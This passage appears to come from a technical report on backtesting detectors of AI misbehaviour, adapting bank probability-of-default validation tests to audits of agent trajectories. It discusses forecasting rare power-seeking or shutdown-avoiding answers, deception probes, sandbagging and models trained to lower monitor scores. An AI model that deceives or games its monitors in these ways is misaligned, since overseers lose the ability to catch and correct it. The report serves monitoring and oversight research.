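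In tests with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, forecasts for 90,000 queries based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. The method's forecasts of the worst query's probability were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries.

One experiment comes closer to deception. The team wrote 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one answer meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. They then forecast how often a prompt would lead the model to prefer the misaligned answer, using small samples in which none had. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 11, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method.

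The factor of 11 is a forecast error with no confidence level attached, though it is impressive for something that never occurred in the sample. The method depends on only ten queries, and Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates among the improvements still needed. They also draw the test and deployment queries from the same source, so the forecasts don't allow for users or attackers who change their behaviour. The method is also harder to use on agents. A developer has to estimate an elicitation probability for each task, which may mean running a long task hundreds of times, and has to recognise the behaviour reliably in every run.

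Later work tries to measure small probabilities with less computation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's activations to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, samples from that version, and then reweights the answers to match the original model. It can estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 with 500 samples, whereas direct sampling would need 10,000 to see one harmful answer on average. The result applies only to a single query. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) targets probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and warns that an underestimate can hide a real failure and an overestimate can misdirect auditors.

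In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare events in stages. They first sample prompts at random and keep those with the most extreme responses, then search near them for prompts with even more extreme responses, and repeat. To get the overall probability, they multiply the shares kept at each stage by the share of the last sample that reaches the target. For example, if they kept 10% at each of three stages and 20% of the last sample reached the target, the probability would be 0.1³ × 0.2, or 0.02%. They needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produce extremely long responses.

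Eshra and colleagues use a mathematical rule to generate prompts from word fragments, so that the probability of each prompt is known. They therefore describe their results as reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how common a behaviour is in deployment. The results can't replace the base rate in a calculation of precision. A developer can still use these methods to find the kinds of task on which a model comes closest to misbehaving, and audit more real trajectories from those tasks. The extra audits should form a separate band with its own bound, because mixing them into the random sample would distort the rate for everything else.

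## Backtesting predicted rates against audited outcomes

The developers of the invented detector now have a predicted rate of misbehaviour for each score band and for their traffic as a whole. Backtesting compares these predictions with what reviewers later find. The Basel Committee requires a bank with internal ratings to compare the realised default rate with the PD for every grade at least once a year, using as long a history as possible, and to show that the realised rate lies within the expected range. The bank also needs written standards for when the gap is large enough to doubt a PD. If defaults keep exceeding the predictions, it must raise its PDs.

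The comparison is fair only if the prediction was made before the outcomes were known. The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area, and its *Instructions for reporting the validation results of internal models* (2019) require them to test the PDs that were in force at the start of the year. Banks must also report how many customers they left out of the test because of outdated ratings, and how many of those customers defaulted. For a detector, the counterpart would be trajectories that it failed to score, perhaps because it timed out on very long ones.

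### Testing a single grade

The simplest test takes one grade with n units and a predicted rate q. Its null hypothesis, the claim it tries to refute, is that the true rate is no higher than q. If the units are independent and the true rate is exactly q, the chance of k or more positives is

Σ C(n, i) × q^i × (1 − q)^(n − i), summed over i from k to n

This chance is the p-value of the binomial test. A developer who tests at the 5% level rejects the prediction if the p-value is 5% or less.

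The ECB uses a similar test, the Jeffreys test. Its Bayesian prior in effect adds half a positive and half a negative to the data. After D positives among N units, the true rate has a Beta(D + ½, N − D + ½) distribution, and the p-value is the probability under this distribution that the true rate is below the prediction. The null hypothesis is again that the prediction is high enough. Banks run the test on each grade and on the whole portfolio. According to the ECB's *Instructions for supervised entities on how to complete the form* (2024), the largest banks must report validation results for all their approved internal models.

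The two tests differ most when positives are few. Suppose reviewers audit 1,000 random trajectories and the predicted rate is 0.1%. At the 5% level, the binomial test rejects the prediction if they find four or more positives, and the Jeffreys test rejects it if they find three or more. If the prediction is correct, the binomial test still rejects it 1.9% of the time and the Jeffreys test 8.0% of the time, compared with the nominal 5%.

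### When positives cluster

Both tests assume independence, and Tasche gives an example in which the result depends on that assumption. A bank predicts a PD of 1% for a grade with 1,000 borrowers, and 19 of them default within the year. If defaults are independent, the chance of 19 or more is 0.7%, so the bank has to reject its prediction at 99% confidence. If defaults have a correlation of 5% in the one-factor model described in the previous section, the chance is 11.1%, so the bank doesn't have to reject it.

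A larger grade doesn't solve the problem. The Basel Committee studies calculate how many defaults it takes to reject a PD of 1% at 99% confidence:

| Correlation | 1,000 borrowers | 10,000 borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19 (1.9%) | 125 (1.3%) |
| 5% | 35 (3.5%) | 322 (3.2%) |
| 10% | 49 (4.9%) | 470 (4.7%) |
| 20% | 77 (7.7%) | 755 (7.6%) |

If defaults are independent, a grade with ten times as many borrowers has a rejection point much closer to 1%. With a correlation of 5%, the rejection point barely moves, because a bad year affects all 10,000 borrowers at once. The studies conclude that the plain binomial test works best as an early warning. A rejection should prompt a closer look at the rating system, but should not by itself lead to the bank losing its approval.

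Assuming a higher correlation raises the upper bound on unseen misbehaviour, which is cautious. But it also makes the backtest more lenient, because reviewers can find more misbehaviour before the predicted rate is rejected. A developer who wanted to look good could assume independence for the bound and strong correlation for the backtest. To prevent this, developers should use the same fixed value for both.

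The assumption that outcomes are independent is easier to defend when the prediction already reflects current conditions. Tasche distinguishes between PDs that a bank updates as the economy changes and PDs averaged over a whole economic cycle. Updated PDs already include much of the economy's shared effect on borrowers, so defaults may be close to independent given the forecast. Averaged PDs leave that effect out, so defaults remain correlated. The same reasoning suggests that a misbehaviour rate predicted for one model version on a known mix of tasks is easier to test than a rate meant to hold for every version.

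### How much a test can miss

A prediction that passes a backtest may still be badly wrong, especially when the predicted rate is low. The next table continues the example of 1,000 independent audits and a predicted rate of 0.1%, where the binomial test rejects the prediction if four or more audits are positive.

| True rate | Chance that the test rejects the prediction |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (prediction correct) | 2% |
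| 0.2% | 14% |
| 0.3% | 35% |
| 0.5% | 74% |
| 1% | 99% |

If misbehaviour is three times as common as predicted, the test will miss this about two times in three. The Jeffreys test would detect it 58% of the time, but would also reject correct predictions more often. Clustering makes an underestimate harder to detect. With a 5% correlation, there is about a 5% chance of four or more positives even if the prediction is correct, so four positives would give the developers only weak evidence that it was too low.

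The assumed base rate for the invented detector was 0.1%. If the true rate were 0.3%, there would be three times as many misbehaving trajectories, and the detector would miss three times as many. A developer who reports that a backtest "did not reject" the prediction should therefore also report which errors the test could have caught.

### Testing all the grades together

If 20 grades are tested separately at the 5% level and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false rejection is 64% even when every prediction is right. *Validation of credit default probabilities via multiple testing procedures* (2010) treats this as a central problem of PD validation and applies procedures that control errors across all grades at once. The simplest such procedure, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests.

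The Hosmer–Lemeshow test combines the grades into one statistic. With nᵢ units, dᵢ positives and a predicted rate of qᵢ in grade i, it is

H = Σ (nᵢqᵢ − dᵢ)² / [nᵢqᵢ(1 − qᵢ)]

Each term is the squared gap between the predicted and observed number of positives, divided by the variance that the prediction implies. If the null hypothesis that all the predictions are exactly right holds, and units are independent and numerous, H follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are grades. Because the gap is squared, a rate predicted too high counts against the developers as much as one predicted too low.

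The Basel Committee studies warn that the chi-squared approximation can be poor when PDs are very small, and the invented detector illustrates the problem. Its developers expected 60 misbehaving trajectories among the 309 in the high grade, 35 among the 3,025 in the middle grade and 5 among the 96,666 in the low grade. Suppose reviewers audit the whole high grade and 500 random trajectories from each of the other two.

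| Grade | Audited | Predicted positives | Found (invented) | Contribution to H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 309 | 60 | 70 | 2.1 |
| Middle | 500 | 5.8 | 9 | 1.8 |
| Low | 500 | 0.026 | 1 | 36.7 |

H is 40.6, and a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds that less than once in 100 million times. Nearly all of H comes from one trajectory. The binomial test gives a much less extreme result, a 2.6% chance of one or more positives among the 500 low-grade audits. The Bonferroni correction for three grades requires a p-value below 1.7%, so this result is not significant. The developers should still read that trajectory carefully, but it is much weaker evidence than H suggests. With predicted counts this small, they should use an exact binomial test for each grade and correct for the number of tests.

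### The Brier score and Spiegelhalter's test

A developer whose detector gives every unit its own probability can also test without grades. The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, is the average squared error of the probabilities:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ)²

Here yᵢ is 1 if unit i misbehaved and 0 if it didn't, and pᵢ is its predicted probability of misbehaviour. A perfect score is zero. A detector that gives all 100,000 monthly trajectories a probability of zero has an error of 1 on each of the 100 misbehaving ones and no error on the rest. Its Brier score is therefore 0.001, which is nearly perfect, even though it never detects anything. The score of such a detector equals the base rate, so it improves as misbehaviour becomes rarer.

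The Basel Committee studies therefore recommend judging a Brier score only against the score of the "trivial forecast", which gives every unit the base rate π. The trivial forecast scores π(1 − π), or 0.000999 here. Exactly correct predictions for the invented detector's three grades score 0.00088, a 12% improvement. The three scores differ only in the fourth decimal place, although the invented detector catches 60% of misbehaviour and the other two forecasts catch none.

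Spiegelhalter's test asks whether a Brier score is as large as the predictions themselves imply. Its null hypothesis is that every pᵢ is correct. In that case, if the units are independent:

1. The expected Brier score is (1/n) × Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).
2. Its variance is (1/n²) × Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(1 − 2pᵢ)².
3. The observed score minus the expected one, divided by the square root of the variance, roughly follows a standard normal distribution. Values beyond ±1.96 reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level.

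The two toy detectors from the first section show how Spiegelhalter's test complements AUROC. The detector that gave every trajectory a probability of 0.1% has a test statistic of exactly zero, so it passes the test, but AUROC reveals that it cannot rank anything. The other detector ranked perfectly, so it passes on AUROC, but it gave every honest trajectory a probability of 0.9%. Its Brier score of 0.00008 is excellent, at less than a tenth of the trivial forecast's, but its own probabilities imply a score of about 0.0089. The test statistic is −30, and the test rejects the detector because its score is far better than its probabilities imply.

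Tasche recommends the test for individual PDs because it avoids averaging them within a grade, which can distort the variance. Its weakness is that errors can cancel out. The gap between the observed and expected scores equals (1/n) × Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ)(1 − 2pᵢ). When all the probabilities are small, the last factor is close to 1, and the test does little more than compare the total number of positives with the total predicted. Suppose the middle grade contained 5 misbehaving trajectories instead of the predicted 35, and the low grade contained 35 instead of the predicted 5. The predictions would still pass the test because the total would be right, even though the low grade's observed rate was seven times its predicted rate.

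### Using several periods

Tests on a single period need an assumption about how units within it depend on each other. The normal test avoids this by treating each period's rate as one observation. Its null hypothesis is that the true rate is no higher than q, and it rejects this if

average rate over T periods > q + (σ̂ / √T) × Φ⁻¹(1 − α)

Here σ̂ is the standard deviation of the T observed rates and α is the significance level of the test. If positives cluster, the rates vary more from period to period, so σ̂ is larger and the test rejects the predicted rate only when the gap between predicted and observed rates is bigger.

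Suppose reviewers audit 1,000 random trajectories in each of five months, with a predicted rate of 0.1%. In one series they find 2, 1, 3, 2 and 2 positives, and in another they find 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. Both average 0.2%. At the 5% level, the normal test rejects the prediction for the first series, where the threshold is 0.15%, but not for the second, where it is 0.43%. The binomial test rejects it for both, because at the predicted rate there is only a 3.2% chance of ten or more positives among 5,000 independent trajectories. Ten cases in a single month look more like one incident than a higher general rate, though the developers would still want to investigate.

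The test loses power because five months provide only five observations. Tasche simulated it with a predicted PD of 2% and five years of data. At a nominal level of 10%, it rejected the prediction 30% of the time when the true PD was 2.5%, and 99% of the time when it was 5%. At a nominal level of 1%, it rejected a correct prediction 2% of the time, because the normal approximation is rough with so few periods. In the Basel Committee studies, a portfolio of 1,000 borrowers had forecasts between 0.1% and 0.6%, each 0.05 percentage points too low for five years. At the 5% level, the test missed the error 84% of the time with independent defaults and 93% of the time with correlated ones.

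The normal test also assumes that periods are independent, but bad years tend to follow bad years. Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic backtesting of probability of default models with regulatory data*, address this with a binomial test that corrects for clustering both within and between years. They applied it to data from banks across the EU. Thiele reports in *PD Model Backtesting in the Spotlight* that between 3% and 17% of loans to small and medium-sized companies had PDs that looked wrong, depending on whether they used the uncorrected test, a version corrected only for clustering within years, or the full correction. In Casellina and colleagues' simulations, the version corrected only within years still rejected sound models too often. The choice of test can change the results considerably, which is a good reason to make it before seeing the outcomes.

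### When only flagged cases have outcomes

All these tests need outcomes from every part of the score range, but developers usually have them only for cases that raised an alarm. Lenders have the reverse problem. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues explain in *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) that lenders build and evaluate scoring models on applicants they accepted, so they have outcomes only for the cases that looked safe.

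Reviewing every alarm is enough to backtest a detector's precision, but it gives only a lower limit on the rate of misbehaviour. *CARE* (2026), which describes an inspection system for customer-service agents, explicitly presents its defect rate as a lower limit. It divides confirmed bad cases by all cases, including those the system never inspected or could not resolve. If the confirmations are correct, the true defect rate is at least this high and may be far higher.

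In the invented example, suppose the detector's FPR is at its certified limit of 0.75%. It then raises 809 alarms a month, of which 60 are correct, and leaves 99,191 trajectories unflagged. The developers want to know the detector's recall, which is another name for its TPR. They audit 1,000 random unflagged trajectories and find no misbehaviour:

1. The 95% upper bound on the rate of misbehaviour among unflagged trajectories is 1 − 0.05^(1/1000), or 0.299%.
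2. Multiplied by 99,191, this allows about 297 missed cases a month.
3. Recall could then be as low as 60 / (60 + 297), or 17%.

The developers had already estimated a recall of 60% from the test set, with an interval from 36% to 81%, so this audit adds nothing to what they knew. A recall of 60% implies 40 misses, and they would need more than 7,000 clean audits to rule out more than that. If there really were 40 misses, an audit that large would probably find some of them. Suppose the developers audited 10,000 and found four misses. Their best estimate would be 40 misses in total, but the upper bound would be about 90, which implies a recall of at least 40%.

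The detector's ranking is just as uncertain. *Redesigning ratings*, by Kraft, Kroisandt and Müller, shows how a bank can estimate upper and lower bounds on the AUROC and accuracy ratio when it has outcomes only for accepted applicants. Applied to the clean audit of 1,000, the same idea gives an AUROC in deployment of about 0.99 if the 297 possible misses all scored just below the threshold, and about 0.17 if they all scored lower than every honest trajectory. The second case is far-fetched, but neither the review of alarms nor the clean audit rules it out.

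### Random and stratified audits

Audits can be used to estimate a rate only if every unit had a known chance of selection. Reviewers who pick whatever looks odd may find more misbehaviour, but their findings can't be used to calculate how much there is in the rest. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a proposal for checking whether people still understand research that AI has automated, gives auditors wide discretion but recommends that some audits be random or stratified so that trends are meaningful. It calculates that if a quarter of the work fails, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. With 40 misses among 99,191 unflagged trajectories, a 99% chance of finding at least one takes nearly 11,000 audits.

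A stratified audit uses the detector's scores to spend this effort better. The developers divide the traffic into bands, choose how many units to audit in each, and sample at random within the band. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends such oversampling for rare but critical categories, and gives the example of mental health crises that make up only 5% of conversations. To estimate a rate for all traffic, the developers then have to undo the oversampling. If they audit n of a band's N units, each positive they find counts as N/n positives:

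estimated total = Σ (Nᵢ / nᵢ) × positives found in band i

In the audit used for the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, reviewers examined all 309 trajectories in the high grade, 500 of the 3,025 in the middle grade and 500 of the 96,666 in the low grade. Each positive therefore counts once in the high grade, about 6 times in the middle grade and about 193 times in the low grade. The reviewers found 70, 9 and 1 positives respectively, which gives an estimate of 70 + 54 + 193 = 317 misbehaving trajectories a month, or 0.32%. Without weights, the estimate would be 80 positives in 1,309 audits, or 6.1%.

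More than half of the estimate comes from the one positive in the low grade. If reviewers had missed it, the estimate would have been 124. Estimates like this need a standard error, which a stratified design usually reduces. If there are actually 35 misses in the middle grade and 5 in the low grade, a random sample of 1,000 audits across both grades estimates the total with a standard error of 63 and has a 67% chance of finding no misses. With 500 audits in each grade, the standard error is 34, and reviewers will almost certainly find at least one miss in the middle grade.

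The drawback is a weaker guarantee about the low grade. If all 500 audits there are clean, the upper bound is 0.6%, which still allows 577 misses in that grade alone. A thousand clean audits spread over both grades would have capped the total at about 298. The right split depends on whether the developers mainly want to estimate the misses they expect, which more audits just below the threshold help with, or to rule out a kind of deception that the detector can't pick up at all, which more audits in the low grade help with. The second aim is often more important for a detector of deceptive behaviour.

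### Turning test results into actions

Bank supervisors often translate test results into traffic-light colours, because a p-value alone doesn't determine what a team should do. *A traffic lights approach to PD validation* (Tasche, 2003) uses two confidence levels, for example 95% and 99.9%. The light is green if the number of defaults is within the 95% range for the predicted rate, yellow if it exceeds that range but is within the 99.9% range, and red if it exceeds both. Bad luck is still a plausible explanation for a yellow light, but a red light means the prediction is almost certainly wrong.

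The colours also depend on the assumed correlation between defaults. With 1,000 borrowers and a PD of 1%, up to 15 defaults are green and up to 21 are yellow if defaults are independent. With a correlation of 5%, the limits rise to about 24 and 50, so the 19 defaults in the earlier example change from yellow to green.

The Basel Committee's rules for trading risk tie a bank's capital requirement to the colours, which depend on how many days in a year the bank's trading result was worse than its model's limit. Up to four such exceptions are green, five to nine are amber, and ten or more are red. A multiplier in the capital calculation is 1.50 in the green zone, rises from 1.70 to 1.92 in the amber zone, and is 2.00 in the red zone. An accurate model can land in the amber zone, but the Committee considers an inaccurate model the more likely explanation. The number of exceptions should generally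 guide the size of the increase, so a bank knows in advance roughly how much each further exception is likely to raise the multiplier.

This report's own application of a similar scheme to the invented detector could look like this. It uses a predicted rate of 0.1% and Tasche's confidence levels, and it assumes that the audits are random and independent.

| Positives in 1,000 audits | Light | Action |
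|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | Green | Keep the predicted rate. |
| 4 or 5 | Yellow | Look for a shared cause, and audit 1,000 new trajectories. |
| 6 or more | Red | Raise the predicted rate, recalculate the precision and the costs of the threshold, and stop unattended runs until someone has explained the excess. |

The follow-up audit after a yellow light needs its own test. The first batch triggered the follow-up because its count was high, so combining the two batches would bias the result upwards. The test also has low power here. If the true rate were 0.3%, the light would be green 65% of the time and red only 8%. Developers may therefore keep using the prediction after a green light, but that result isn't evidence that the prediction is right.

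A test can also combine colours from several years. In a version that the Basel Committee studies attribute to Blochwitz, Hohl and Wehn, each year gets one of four colours, which have probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% if the PD is correct. One yellow year is weak evidence against the PD, but five in a row would be very unlikely if the PD were correct. In simulations, this test generally detected errors more often than the normal test but was slightly less robust when its assumptions failed. The studies suggest using both.

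The ECB adds a scale based on the size of the error. A bank's validators call a deficiency "major" if it could change the bank's risk-weighted assets, the basis for its capital requirements, by 5% to 10%, and "severe" if the change could be larger. Statistical significance alone would be misleading, since a grade with very many borrowers can fail a test because of a trivial error. A detector's developers could measure the size of an error by how many extra misbehaving trajectories the detector misses each month, or how many extra hours of review the error causes.

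### When to pool periods or grades

Pooling is the most obvious way to gain power. If the developers combine three months of 1,000 audits each, the binomial test rejects a prediction of 0.1% at seven or more positives, and it catches a true rate of 0.3% about 79% of the time, compared with 35% for a single month. Pooling is legitimate if the prediction, model, detector, threshold and definition of misbehaviour stayed the same throughout. The ECB similarly lets banks with few defaults combine three years of data when they test whether discrimination, measured by the AUROC, has fallen.

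The developers also have to decide whether to average the monthly rates or pool all the audits. Kurth, Nendel and Streicher (2023), in *A Hypothesis Test for the Long-Term Calibration in Rating Systems*, point out that a bank's long-run default rate is the average of its one-year rates, not the share of all customer records that ended in default. If reviewers find 5 positives among 500 audits in one month and none among 4,500 in the next, the average of the monthly rates is 0.5%, but the pooled rate is 0.1%. The number of audits often depends on how many reviewers were free, which has nothing to do with risk. In that case, it makes sense to weight each month's rate by its traffic.

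Many banks calculate a one-year default rate every quarter. Because these periods overlap, a single default can appear in four successive rates, which makes the rates correlated. A test that treats them as independent uses the wrong acceptance range. Kurth and colleagues show how to include the correlation in the variance of the long-run rate. The same problem arises when a dashboard shows a detector's 30-day rate every week. One bad day can raise four or five weekly figures, which might look like a persistent trend. Using periods that don't overlap avoids this but gives fewer data points.

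Pooling grades is riskier because a shortfall in one grade can cancel out an excess in another, as it did with Spiegelhalter's test. The total is still worth testing because it determines the number of reviewers and the headline rate. But the low grade should keep its own test, even a weak one, because misbehaviour there raises no alarm. Developers should also decide which periods and grades to combine before they see the counts. Otherwise they could add months with low counts to a month with a high count until the test passes.

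## Checking that results carry over to new models, tasks and users

Pooling several months of audits assumes that nothing important changed between them, and applying a test result to deployment makes the same kind of assumption. The invented detector reached an AUROC of 0.95 on one model doing a certain range of tasks for certain users. The model, tasks and users can all change after validation. A result transfers if it also holds on the new population.

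| What changes | Invented example | What it upsets | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of cases | Security testers start using the agent | FPR, precision, AUROC | Stability index (below) |
| Base rate | Users assign more tasks on which the agent cheats | Precision, predicted rates | Random audits |
| Scores within a class | A new tool makes honest work score higher | Every measure | Stability index for honest cases, new labelled cases for misbehaving ones |
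| The monitored model | The developers deploy a new version | Every measure | A full retest |
| The model's response to monitoring | Training rewards low detector scores | TPR | No bank test does so reliably |

Activation probes are especially likely to fail on a new model version, because it may represent the same behaviour along a different direction in its activations. Transcript monitors avoid this problem because they read ordinary text.

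### Which changes a detector should follow

Banks call a rating point-in-time if it follows the economy, and through-the-cycle if it averages a borrower's risk over good and bad years. In a recession, point-in-time ratings move many borrowers to riskier grades. Through-the-cycle ratings mostly don't change, so the default rate within each grade rises. A bank that uses a through-the-cycle probability of default as a forecast for a recession year will therefore expect too few defaults.

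For a detector, the figures that people act on this month, such as the base rate, the precision and the expected number of alarms, should be point-in-time. The developers should update them for the current model and tasks, and rescale the probabilities when the base rate changes. A misbehaviour rate averaged over several model versions is like a through-the-cycle PD, and it can be badly wrong for the version now in use.

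The score and the alarm threshold should stay fixed until the developers deliberately revise them. If they instead reset the threshold every month so that the top 0.3% of 100,000 trajectories raised an alarm, reviewers would get 300 alarms whether 100 or 10,000 trajectories misbehaved, and the number of alarms would no longer reflect a rise in misbehaviour.

### Watching the scores without labels

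The population stability index compares the current distribution of scores with the one at validation. It needs no outcomes, so a bank can calculate it without waiting a year for defaults. With p₀ for a band's original share of units and p for its current share, the index is

Σ (p − p₀) × log(p / p₀), summed over the bands

Each term is zero if the share hasn't changed and positive otherwise. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the index's name and usual thresholds to a 1994 book by Lewis. An index below 0.10 calls for no action, an index between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and an index above 0.25 may call for a new model.

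The next table applies the index to the invented detector's three grades, in a month when alarms have nearly tripled from 309 to 900.

| Grade | Share at validation | Share this month (invented) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (raises an alarm) | 0.31% | 0.90% | 0.006 |
| Middle | 3.03% | 5.00% | 0.010 |
| Low | 96.67% | 94.10% | 0.001 |

The index is 0.017, far below the first threshold, although the reviewers' workload has nearly tripled. If all the extra alarms came from the low grade, the number of alarms would have to rise to about 4,100 before the index reached 0.10. The usual thresholds, which suit a bank whose borrowers are spread over many grades, are much too lax for a detector whose important cases lie in a tiny top band.

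The thresholds are also the same for every sample size. Potgieter and colleagues simulated samples from an unchanged population with ten equal categories. With 50 borrowers, the index reached 0.25 in 24% of samples. They also simulated a moderate shift, for which the true index was 0.10. With 500 borrowers, the estimate stayed close enough to 0.10 that it almost never reached 0.25. Real World Data Science's *The Hidden Statistics Behind Credit Risk* (2026) makes the same criticism, noting that credit teams may start a model review because a quiet week reduced the sample size.

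If nothing has changed, the index multiplied by the number of units, n, roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with (bands − 1) degrees of freedom. Its average is therefore about (bands − 1)/n. A developer who sorted 20 new misbehaving trajectories into five bands would get an index of about 0.2 on average even with no shift. With 100,000 trajectories and three bands, any index above 0.00006 is statistically significant, so the test would flag shifts too small to matter.

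Potgieter and colleagues therefore test whether the shift is larger than a tolerance δ chosen by the bank. The populations count as similar if no category's share has moved by more than δ. The test statistic is the sum over categories of (p − p₀)²/p₀, where p₀ is a category's original share and p is its new share. The critical value depends on δ, the number of categories and the sample size. δ can't exceed the smallest original share, which is 0.31% for the invented detector. A δ of 0.3 percentage points would allow about 300 extra alarms a month. In the example above, the high grade's share has moved by 0.6 points and the middle grade's by 2, both beyond the tolerance.

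Neither statistic depends much on the misbehaving trajectories, because there are so few of them. If the detector stopped working and scored all 100 misbehaving trajectories in the low grade, alarms would fall from 309 to 249 and the stability index would be about 0.0001.

### Testing for a fall in AUROC

The developers need newly labelled misbehaving and honest trajectories to check whether the detector still separates the two. The ECB has banks compare their current AUROC, measured on a sample built in a similar way, with the AUROC from the initial validation, meaning the validation behind the model's latest approval. A bank that compared each year only with the year before could miss a slow decline.

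Because the two samples contain different cases, their errors are independent, and the test statistic is

z = (old AUROC − new AUROC) / √(old standard error² + new standard error²)

Suppose the invented detector's AUROC falls from 0.95 to 0.90 on a new sample of 20 misbehaving and 400 honest trajectories. The standard errors are again 0.034 and 0.046, so z is 0.05/0.058, or about 0.9, which is below the 1.64 required by a one-sided test at the 5% level. The AUROC would have to fall to about 0.84 for the test to reject the hypothesis that the detector had not got worse.

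Collecting more new cases doesn't solve this. Even with an unlimited new sample, z would only reach 1.5, because the original AUROC would still be uncertain. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 0.90, the developers would need about 165 misbehaving trajectories in each of the two samples. The ECB's version of the test treats the original AUROC as exact, which raises z to 1.1 and lowers the number needed to about 110 new misbehaving trajectories. But if the original AUROC was high by luck, developers using this version will tend to find a decline that never happened.

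A test this weak can't show that a detector works as well on a new model as on the old one. A developer should report the interval for the new AUROC, which here runs from about 0.77 to 0.96 when calculated on the logit scale.

### Tests that may be checked at any time

Developers will want to check the results every week or month, but an ordinary statistical test isn't designed for repeated checks. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) simulated a bank that recalculates a 95% interval each month for three years. All 36 intervals contained the true value in only 14% to 18% of the simulated histories. A team that reacts the first time an interval excludes its prediction will therefore nearly always react to a false alarm eventually.

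An anytime-valid test keeps its error rate however often the team checks the results. It works like a bet against the null hypothesis. The bettor starts with one unit of money and stakes it at odds that would be fair or unfavourable if the hypothesis were true. If it is true, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20, by Ville's inequality. The team can therefore check the total after each case and reject the hypothesis as soon as the money reaches 20 units.

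Such a test for the invented base rate compares the null hypothesis that at most 0.1% of trajectories misbehave with the alternative that 0.3% do.

1. Start at 1 and audit random trajectories one at a time.
2. Multiply by 0.003/0.001 = 3 for each misbehaving trajectory.
3. Multiply by 0.997/0.999 = 0.998 for each honest one.
4. Reject the null hypothesis when the product reaches 20.

Three positives among the first 100 audits would bring the product to 22, and the team could act at once. After 1,000 audits, four positives give a product of 11 and five give 33. The binomial test of the previous section needed only four, so being able to check the results at any time requires one extra positive here. If the true rate is 0.3%, the test takes well over 2,000 audits on average. It also requires the chance of a positive to be no more than 0.1% at every audit, whatever the earlier ones found, so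 a cluster of positives from one incident can trigger it even if the average rate is low.

### Separating the overall level from the ranking

When misbehaviour becomes more common, developers need to know whether to raise every predicted probability or to distrust the detector's scores. Xu studied the same question for mortgages. Falling interest rates lead many borrowers to repay early, so a model may predict too few early repayments while still identifying the borrowers most likely to make them.

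Xu's method starts from the log-odds θ of each predicted probability and assumes that the true log-odds are

α + β × θ

If α is 0 and β is 1, every prediction is right. The intercept α measures the overall level, since adding to it multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. The slope β measures how strongly outcomes depend on the scores. To isolate the slope, Xu asks which loans repaid early, given how many did:

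1. The probability that a particular set of M units has the event is proportional to e^(αM) × e^(β × sum of their θ).
2. Every set of M units has the same first factor.
3. Dividing by the total over all sets of M units cancels that factor, and α disappears.

Suppose exactly one of three trajectories misbehaved. The table shows the probability that it was each of them, under two slopes.

| Predicted odds (invented) | Slope 1 | Slope ½ | Slope ½ divided by slope 1 |
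|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 90% | 71% | 0.78 |
| 1 to 100 | 9.0% | 22% | 2.5 |
| 1 to 1,000 | 0.9% | 7.1% | 7.8 |

If all three odds were five times as high, the percentages would be the same. The last column gives the factors for an anytime-valid test of whether the slope has fallen. The test multiplies these factors together month by month, and a product of 20 is evidence of a lower slope. If the least suspicious trajectory misbehaved in one month and the middle one in the next, the product would reach about 19.

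Doubling every θ would halve the slope but leave the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. A fall in slope is a reason to investigate the scores, but it does not by itself prove that the AUROC has fallen.

Xu applied the method to 1.3 million US mortgages, in monthly samples of 20,000 loans. For a model retrained every January, random draws with a constant slope reproduced 78% of the variation in monthly AUROC from 2004 to 2015, and 70% from 2016 to August 2025. The 95% intervals are wide, at 57% to 100% and 48% to 100%. Most of the variation in AUROC could thus occur without a change in the relationship between scores and outcomes. In the later period, the test of the overall level raised an alarm in January 2018, while the test for an unacceptably low slope never did. A more sensitive rule, which tests for any change in slope, signalled a decline in April 2018 for a model that Xu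 had left unchanged since 2015.

The method is slow, though. In simulations with 4,000 loans a month, a version of the slope test took a median of 45 months to detect a large drop, and few AI models stay in use that long. A rival test took 16 months, but it also raised an alarm in 81% of simulations in which only the overall level had changed.

The invented detector has even less data, because 1,000 random audits find about one misbehaving trajectory a month and Xu skips months with fewer than five events. Its developers could apply the test to the reviewed alarms, which include about 60 misbehaving trajectories a month. Selecting cases by score doesn't bias the slope if the logistic formula holds, but the result would cover only scores above the threshold.

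### How deception probes have transferred

In February 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for probes on Llama 3.3 70B. They trained the probes on simple true statements, which the model processed after being told to be either honest or deceptive. They then tested them on quite different material, including cases where a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety tests (sandbagging). The results suggested that one direction in the activations might represent deception in general.

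Work in 2026 has mostly found weaker transfer, on smaller models. Natarajan and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on Gemma 2 9B, and its AUROC averaged 0.689 across ten deception datasets. On one part of the MASK benchmark it was 0.374, so the probe usually scored honest answers higher than deceptive ones. Probes trained on data from the test dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Across 2,000 probes, the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 71% of the variation in AUROC, far more than the layer or the training facts. A prompt about lying under pressure raised the MASK result to 0.697, but the researchers picked that prompt after seeing the test results.

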